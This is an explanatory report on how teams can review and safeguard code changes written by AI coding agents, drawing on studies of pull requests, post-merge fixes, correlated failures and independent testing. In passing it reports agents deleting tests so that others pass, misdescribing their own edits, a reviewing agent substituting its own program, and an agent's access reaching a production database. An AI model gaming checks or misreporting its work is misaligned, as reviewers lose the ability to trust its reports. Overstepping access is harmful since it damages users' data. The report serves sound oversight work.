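Amazon also says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", which seems inconsistent with its own description. The engineer may have written every line, but the wrong assumption came from the AI tool. A rule covering only AI-written code would have missed this change, and a rule covering AI-assisted changes would have caught it only if the engineer had mentioned asking the tool for advice.

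Internal documents described in the press point to a different rule, under which changes to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers would need stricter checks for 90 days. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deployment. Amazon's denial does not contradict this, because the extra review depends on which system a change affects, not on whether AI helped write it.

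There seems to be no public account of what replaced the 90-day measures or whether they reduced outages. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has released no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes. In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The memo recommends judging work by long-term outcomes and warns against treating the number of code changes and reviews as a target. An approval rule makes that mistake more likely, since sign-offs are much easier to count than the outages they prevent.

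### What maintainers reject

A careful reviewer can find problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

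The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches won approval 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejections were about style or project standards. In others, the maintainers judged that the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

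The models had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a June 2026 test in which more than 20 maintainers defined what they would merge into their own projects. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reported that the most capable models still struggled. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

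The 68% figure also means that almost a third of the human patches that had satisfied one reviewer did not satisfy another, so a single approval is a noisy signal even when the reviewer is an expert.

### How much review agents' changes get

Many agent-assisted changes get no recorded review from anyone but their author. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of pull requests from the same popular GitHub projects. The table covers only the merged pull requests, with averages across all contributors.

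| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No outside comment or review | Average reviews | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% | 3.2 | 2.4 days |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79% | 0.3 | 0.4 days |
| A person, with no agent identified | 140,042 | 20% | 5.3 | 3.1 days |

People with no earlier code in a project got the least scrutiny when they worked with an agent, although such newcomers normally get close scrutiny. Projects merged 87% of these newcomers' accepted changes without outside comment, after an average of about four hours.

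The person who opened the pull request may have read the agent's code carefully first, which these figures would not show. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people give agents the easier tasks. But pull requests from the agents' own accounts got plenty of review, so reviewers do not skip review just because an agent wrote the code. They may assume that a person who opens a pull request under their own name has already checked it.

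By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human-written changes, though projects still merged them faster. Codex's changes drew significantly fewer comments than the other agents', so an average across agents depends on which ones are included.

A change can receive many review comments but little human attention. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 72% of the review comments on agents' changes came from other agents. AI reviewers alone looked at 58% of the agents' reviewed changes, and people alone looked at 8%. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% of the human comments on changes written by people.

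Reviewing AI code properly also seems to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### What happens after the merge

If light review let many more mistakes through, agents' changes should need more repairs later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem in a merged change within 30 days. They used a language model to confirm the matches and checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

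Of 2,012 agent changes from the first half of 2025, 3.68% needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.10 and 2.39. About half of the fixes came within a week. The same agent wrote 70% of the fixes to agents' changes, so part of the gap may exist because teams with an agent can easily repair small faults that other teams would leave alone.

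Reversals show a less consistent pattern. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found a reversal after 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Rates for three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages attached to later edits of the most-changed file, so the count can include reversals of other changes to that file. It also misses cases where someone rewrote the code without mentioning a reversal.

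How agents' code compares with human code can depend on the measure used. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares published studies that followed code for between three days and more than five months. One study found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed corrections at 1.49 times the rate. Most of the data comes from 2025, and newer agents may do better or worse.

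### Every AI change, or only the risky ones?

A blanket review rule, like the one Amazon denies having, is easy to state. It spares people from judging how dangerous each change is, so they can't mislabel a dangerous one as routine. It also gives junior developers a reason to ask for help. A company that is still learning what its agents get wrong can find out by reviewing every change.

The rule still depends on people admitting that they used AI. Gao and colleagues examined contribution documents from 145 projects and found guidance on AI agents in only 13% of them, most often a request to disclose when agents were used. Disclosure alone may not change reviews much. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

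AI authorship is also a weak guide to risk. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes by agents and 1,000 by people. At the rates Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, about 37 agent changes and 23 human ones would need a fix. Giving every agent change extra review would cover 61% of the changes needing a fix, only slightly more than the 50% expected from reviewing half of all changes at random.

The larger problem is that senior engineers have limited time for reviews. The Stack reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of its code. At that level, a rule for AI changes is nearly a rule for all changes. Suppose the shop's agents finish 100 changes a week and its senior engineers have 20 hours to review them. Reviewing every change would leave 12 minutes for each, while reviewing only the 10 changes to critical code would leave two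 hours for each.

Suppose a 12-minute review catches 40% of serious mistakes and a two-hour review catches 80%. The risk rule then catches more of them than the short review would, as long as it sends more than half of the dangerous changes to a senior engineer. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows that a team would have to measure how much reviewers miss when they hurry and how often the rule misclassifies a change.

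Predicting which changes contain a mistake is hard. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same when they were merged as those that didn't. The main exception was the number of commits, the separate saved steps that make up a change. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

The type of task doesn't determine who should approve a change either. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Speeding up the shop's checkout is a performance improvement, the type with the lowest rate. But projects also merged 79% of agents' changes to automated pipelines, where a mistake can disable the checks on everything else.

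The harm a mistake would do is easier to predict, because it depends mostly on where the code is. The shop already has a list of critical code that it closes to agents, and can use the same list to decide who reviews a change. The pipeline should check the list against the files that changed, not the agent's summary, because agents sometimes misdescribe their own edits. If the agent called its new calculation "a speed improvement with no effect on prices", a rule based on that description would send it for light review.

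A change that the list does not cover should get the careful review until someone classifies it. The same rule should apply to changes written by people, because a wrong total costs the shop the same amount whoever wrote the code. The shop should choose reviewers for their relevant knowledge rather than their seniority. The best reviewer for the price calculation is whoever knows what customers can put in a basket, and that may be a junior developer who handles complaints about foreign orders.

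### AI reviewers as a first filter

The other 90 changes still need some review, and an AI reviewer can read all of them. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* recommends an "adversarial review", in which a model looks for security holes, missing tests and wrong assumptions before a person sees the change. If the model finds any of these problems, the change goes back to the agent. In one GitLab project where AI generated 95% of the code, four engineers produced 259 change requests in two weeks, or more than six per engineer per working day. That is too many for anyone to study closely alongside other work.

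Measured results are scarce. The studies of pull requests count how often AI reviewers comment but not how many real mistakes they find or miss. GitLab credits its project's success to automated checks and good documentation but gives no figures for defects.

Having an AI reviewer filter changes before a person sees them could help. As a rough example, suppose ten of the shop's 100 weekly changes contain a serious mistake, and a human reviewer alone would catch five. If the AI reviewer catches six and the person catches half of the remaining four, only two get through. If the person assumes the AI reviewer found everything and stops looking, four get through. That is still better than the five that would get through with the human alone, but the shop loses most of the benefit of a second reviewer.

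A team can therefore let an AI reviewer send back any change, since a false alarm does little harm, but still require a person to approve critical code. The team should also record any mistakes the AI reviewer missed that a person or a customer found later. After a few months, those records would show which kinds of change need less human attention.

### What a reviewable change contains

A reviewer can do much more in 12 minutes if the change arrives with the right evidence. The shop's agent could attach this to its pull request:

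```
Purpose:     faster checkout; totals should stay the same
Assumption:  all items in an order share a currency (NOT CHECKED)
Changed:     14 lines in order_total, nothing else
Speed test:  50-item order in under 0.1 s (old code fails)
Totals:      10,000 past orders recalculated, 200 differ
Way back:    turn off fast_total_flag; stored data unchanged
```

Like a written plan, the "assumption" line gives the reviewer a statement to confirm or reject. The agent should also state how it checked each assumption. The agent may leave out assumptions it did not identify, so the reviewer cannot treat the list as complete.

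A small change gives reviewers less to read, and a clearly laid-out description may also help them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' changes when the descriptions were more structured, though those changes may also have been simpler and so easier to describe clearly.

The speed test fails on the old code, so passing it shows that the change achieves something. GitLab requires a failing test before an agent starts any task. Its pipeline can also reject a change that reduces the number of tests, because agents sometimes delete a test to make the others pass. But a speed test alone would be dangerous for the shop, because the faulty calculation passes it easily.

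The shop also needs tests that pass both before and after the change. GitLab recommends writing these "characterization tests" before reorganising old code, to record what it currently does. Recalculating past orders serves the same purpose with real data, and the reviewer can open any of the 200 that differ to see why.

The pipeline should produce the "changed", "speed test" and "totals" lines itself so that a mistaken summary by the agent cannot hide a failed check. The "way back" line shows the people who decide on deployment and release that they can return to the old calculation without repairing the database. Someone can confirm this by turning the flag on and off in the test copy before any customer sees a new price.

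## What if one wrong assumption defeats several safeguards at once?

The shop now has tests, a guard, an alert, a reviewer, a feature flag and a staged release, but a single mistake about currencies could still defeat more than one of them. Agents often write several of these safeguards in the same session as the code, and can build the same mistake into each one. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail at once from one shared cause.

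### The currency assumption in every layer

The agent's new calculation reads the currency of the first item and applies it to the rest. The agent also writes a helper function that creates sample orders for the tests, but it accepts only one currency per order, so no test that uses it can contain an order with mixed currencies. The guard checks that the shop accepts the order's currency, but it also reads only the first item. The alert recalculates a sample of totals and fires if any is wrong by more than 1%, but it too uses a single currency for each order.

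The agent then explains in its pull request that "each order has one currency, so the code now looks it up once". A reviewer who compares the code with the explanation finds that they match.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What happens with mixed orders |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tests | Sample orders with one currency | They all pass |
| The agent's guard | The first item's currency | It lets the orders through |
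| The agent's alert | A recalculation with one currency | It never fires |
| A reviewer who trusts the explanation | The agent's account of an order | The reviewer approves |
| Comparison with the old calculation | Real orders and the old code | 200 totals an hour differ |
| Release to 5% of orders | A count of orders | 10 totals an hour are wrong instead of 200 |
| Feature flag | A switch between two versions | It restores the old totals once someone turns it off |

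The comparison, the staged release and the flag still work because none of them depends on the agent's assumption about what an order contains. But someone needs a reason to turn off the flag, and only the comparison provides one before customers complain.

### Why another check may add little

Suppose a team has four checks, and each misses 20% of mistakes. If the checks fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, all four miss only 0.2⁴ of mistakes, or 0.16%. Now suppose that in 10% of cases the mistake comes from an assumption that all four checks share, and they all miss it:

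share that gets through = 10% + (90% × 0.16%) ≈ 10.1%

That is about 63 times as many mistakes. The figures are invented, but they show why an extra check should not share the assumption. Adding a fifth check that does share it would still let 10% of mistakes through, even if that check caught 99% of the mistakes with other causes. Adding one that misses half of all mistakes, independently of the other four checks, would cut the total to about 5.1%.

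A team has to record how often its checks miss the same mistake, because measuring each check separately would not reveal the problem. Each check misses 28% of mistakes overall, and if the team multiplied four such rates, it would expect only 0.6% of mistakes to get through.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Engineers once hoped that if separate people wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, a system runs several such versions and uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

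Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

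Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Some of the shared failures involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching cannot fully explain them.

Some of the shared mistakes resembled the currency assumption. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge, since the specification was clear on these points.

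Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. They cited their own study of six programs, where the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input. Counting identical faults therefore does not test whether programs fail independently. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

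In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the critics. Redundancy can still help, despite the strong evidence against assuming independence. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and groups of three on 0.004%, so voting removed about 94% of failures.

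### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. It combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

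The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages, but none of the 11 accepted programs written by Codex failed on any input.

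Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared imperfect programs from 12 models on 224 programming problems and found the same pattern, with 66% of pairs failing the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among three programs achieved 27% of the improvement expected from independent failures when one model wrote all three, and 44% when different models did. Rewording the request made little difference. Using a second company's model therefore helps, but less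 than a team might expect.

It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. The studies measured different things, and neither included today's strongest models.

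Changing the harness but not the model may help even less. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related coding tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases of code that passed its tests but remained vulnerable. Of these, 107 came from 26 tasks in which at least three systems left the same type of vulnerability. The shared model could explain this, but so could the shared tasks and prompts. The researchers also chose some tasks to find more examples of particular failures, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often agents leave vulnerabilities.

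### Tests from another source

A model that has just written faulty code tends to write tests that accept the fault. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this with five models on short Python tasks, using faults that were fairly hard to detect. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation and saw only the task description, the tests caught 25%.

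Other remedies did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to check its own work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Both sets ran about 97% of the code, so a coverage report would not have shown which one caught more.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied real bugs in 318 Java methods. When models were given the buggy code, 3.8% of their tests required the buggy behaviour and would fail once somebody fixed the bug. Only 3.0% exposed the bug. When the models were given the corrected code, 0.5% of their tests required the buggy behaviour and 8.5% exposed the bug.

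A team that doesn't know about a bug has no corrected code to show the model. The researchers therefore had the model describe what each method was meant to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. On average, these tests exposed the bug in 73 methods instead of 45. But the descriptions came from the buggy code, and 2.7% of the tests still required the buggy behaviour.

Even a test that fails before a fix and passes afterwards can contain the agent's mistake. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes tests like this that fail on the developer's correct fix.

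A fresh session might not help the shop, because the request to speed up the checkout doesn't mention mixed orders. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that models often skip rules that the request leaves out, and that when models write tests without an explicit list of rules, they fail to check the same ones. In one example, a function for splitting a sum of money returned an empty list when asked to split it among zero people, instead of raising an error. Tests written from an explicit list of rules target such cases directly.

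Someone who handles foreign orders could give the shop's tester the rule that "one order may contain several currencies". The agent could then write the test, because a person would have supplied the missing knowledge. If the agent also wrote the rules, the tests would again share its assumption.

### A reviewer that has not seen the reasoning

An agent's explanation can lead a reviewer to repeat the agent's mistake, which is why Claude Code's classifier does not see the agent's explanations. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested a similar idea on finished work and found that a model caught more errors when it reviewed the work in a new session, without the earlier conversation, than when it reviewed the work twice in the original session. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which uses the same types of review, reports that no raw model output was saved from its same-model sessions,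 so outsiders cannot fully check that part of its evidence.

A model assigned to review code is not necessarily independent of the models that planned and wrote it. In one task studied by Bai and colleagues, a program had to open files named by the user. The planning agent omitted the requirement that the files stay inside one folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result because the program did what the plan described. Reviewers rarely flagged the study's 170 confirmed failures, but the study counted only vulnerabilities that reached the finished code, so it would have missed any that a reviewer caught and the system then fixed.

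A fresh reviewer still reads the same code as the agent, including any comments that state the wrong assumption. If it uses the same model, it also has the same training. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

Letting the reviewer run the program should help, since the program's output doesn't depend on anybody's explanation. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run programs accepted none of 157 faulty ones, but it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. According to its logs, it ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own version and ran only that. A team should therefore have the pipeline run the submitted code and give the reviewer the results.

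The shop's reviewer also needs the agent's list of assumptions, but should see it last. A reviewer who writes down what an order can contain before reading "all items share a currency" is more likely to notice a conflict.

### Outputs from the old program

The old calculation's totals are strong evidence because the shop produced them before the agent started work. But the comparison can still miss the agent's mistake if the agent chooses which orders to compare or dismisses the differences. An agent that assumes one currency per order might remove the 200 mixed-currency orders as corrupt data. The pipeline should therefore select the orders, and a person should inspect some of those whose totals differ.

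The comparison shows only where the two versions disagree. Suppose the old code uses an outdated tax rate for one country, and the agent copies that rate into the new code. Both versions charge the same wrong amount, so the comparison finds no difference. If the agent corrects the rate, a developer who trusts the old totals might change it back.

Bai and colleagues found this kind of inheritance in 42 of their 170 cases. The agent kept an insecure operation from the code it received, sometimes after renaming variables or adding a length check around it. These changes would have passed a comparison on ordinary inputs, because the program behaved as before.

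To find old mistakes, the shop needs a source outside both programs. For the tax rate, this could be the government's published table. An accountant could also calculate the totals for 20 varied orders by hand, without seeing either program's results. The accountant might share a misunderstanding with whoever wrote the old code, but is less likely to share one with the agent.

### Limits that hold whatever the mistake is

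Some safeguards work without detecting the mistake. Sending only 5% of the shop's orders to the new calculation limits the damage from a wrong currency, a wrong tax rate or a fault nobody imagined. An access token without permission to delete storage would have protected PocketOS's database whatever the agent assumed.

Samani and Atkeson use "latitude" for the range of options a system allows a model, and note that something other than the model must enforce it. If the shop's agent writes the code that selects the 5%, a mistake in that code could send every order to the new calculation. The shop should make the selection with its existing release system and keep the agent from changing the settings.

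The choice of orders for the trial matters too. If the shop starts with customers in its own country because they seem safest, the trial may include no mixed orders, in which case no problem will appear until the release reaches customers abroad. A random 5% of all orders would include some mixed ones from the start.

A limit on exposure also works only until it is raised. In the shop, the agent's alert cannot detect wrong totals, so an automatic release would expand from 5% to 100% on schedule. The release system should hold at 5% until a person has examined the totals that differ from the old calculation and explained each type of difference.
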